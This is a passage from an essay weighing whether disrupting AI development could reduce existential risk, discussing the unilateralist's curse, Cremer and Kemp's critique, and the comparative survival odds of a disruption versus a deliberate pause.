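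Even people with good intentions can misjudge the effects of a disruption, and those who most overestimate its benefits are the most likely to cause one. Shulman and Thornley similarly point out that the developers who most underestimate the dangers of an AI system are, other things being equal, the most likely to release it. Suppose 20 groups could each cause a disruption that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly believing it would do more good. The chance that at least one group makes that mistake is 64%. Each group should therefore want much stronger evidence than it would need if the decision affected only its own members, and should take seriously that the others have held back.

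Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, worry that research on existential risk could help people justify dangerous actions. They criticise the "techno-utopian approach", which combines support for enhancing human beings, a wish to maximise total wellbeing, and the belief that the far future should usually take priority. They argue that few people hold these views, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism. They also warn of "securitisation", or treating a problem as such an emergency that the normal limits on power no longer apply.

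In one of their examples, people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never develop much more technology. Bostrom's original definition would count this as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that definition has to count a permanent end to AI progress as a disaster comparable to extinction, but others might see it as a perfectly good future. People who agree on every fact about a disruption could therefore still disagree about whether it had saved humanity or ruined its future.

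Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to leave policy to a more democratic and cautious process. This would make it harder to justify a war with a speculative estimate that it would cut the risk from AI by, say, three percentage points. But people will make such claims whether or not researchers study them, and careful research can show how weak the evidence is.

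### A deliberate pause instead

A deliberate pause could provide the same extra time as a disruption without killing anyone. Suppose either one would cut AI risk from 20% to 15%. If the disruption kills 10% of people, someone alive today has a 76.5% chance of surviving both it and AI, compared with 80% if there is neither a disruption nor a pause, and 85% with a successful pause.

The usual reply is that a pause isn't achievable because rival companies and states won't stop. But an attempt with only a 10% chance of success would still be better than the disaster, since it would raise the chance of survival to 80.5%, assuming failure did no harm.

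The weak point in this comparison is the assumption that a failed attempt does no harm. Bostrom lists many ways a pause attempt could backfire. Development might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. People who called for a pause too early might lose credibility, and a government strong enough to enforce one might become oppressive. An attempt with a 10% chance of success would do more harm than good if failure raised the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

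Some kinds of pause are safer to attempt than others. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take more precautions, because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends once a competitor catches up. But he noted in early 2026 that any lead was only a few months. The United States and China might also agree to suspend large training runs temporarily and let inspectors check each other's data centres. He thinks a short pause would help most after very capable AI exists but before its developers release it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system, and a catastrophe can't be timed to happen then.

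Several of the dangers he lists, such as secret military projects and an overhang, apply to disruptions too. If they are good reasons to reject a pause, they are also reasons not to cause a disruption, which would kill people as well. A government powerful enough to disrupt AI development around the world could usually try negotiating first.

The reply that a pause isn't achievable is stronger when we are judging a disruption that nobody chose. If a financial crash slows AI by two years, we should compare it with what would have happened without the crash, which may well have been a continued race. The crash might then have made humanity safer, even though causing it would have been wrong.
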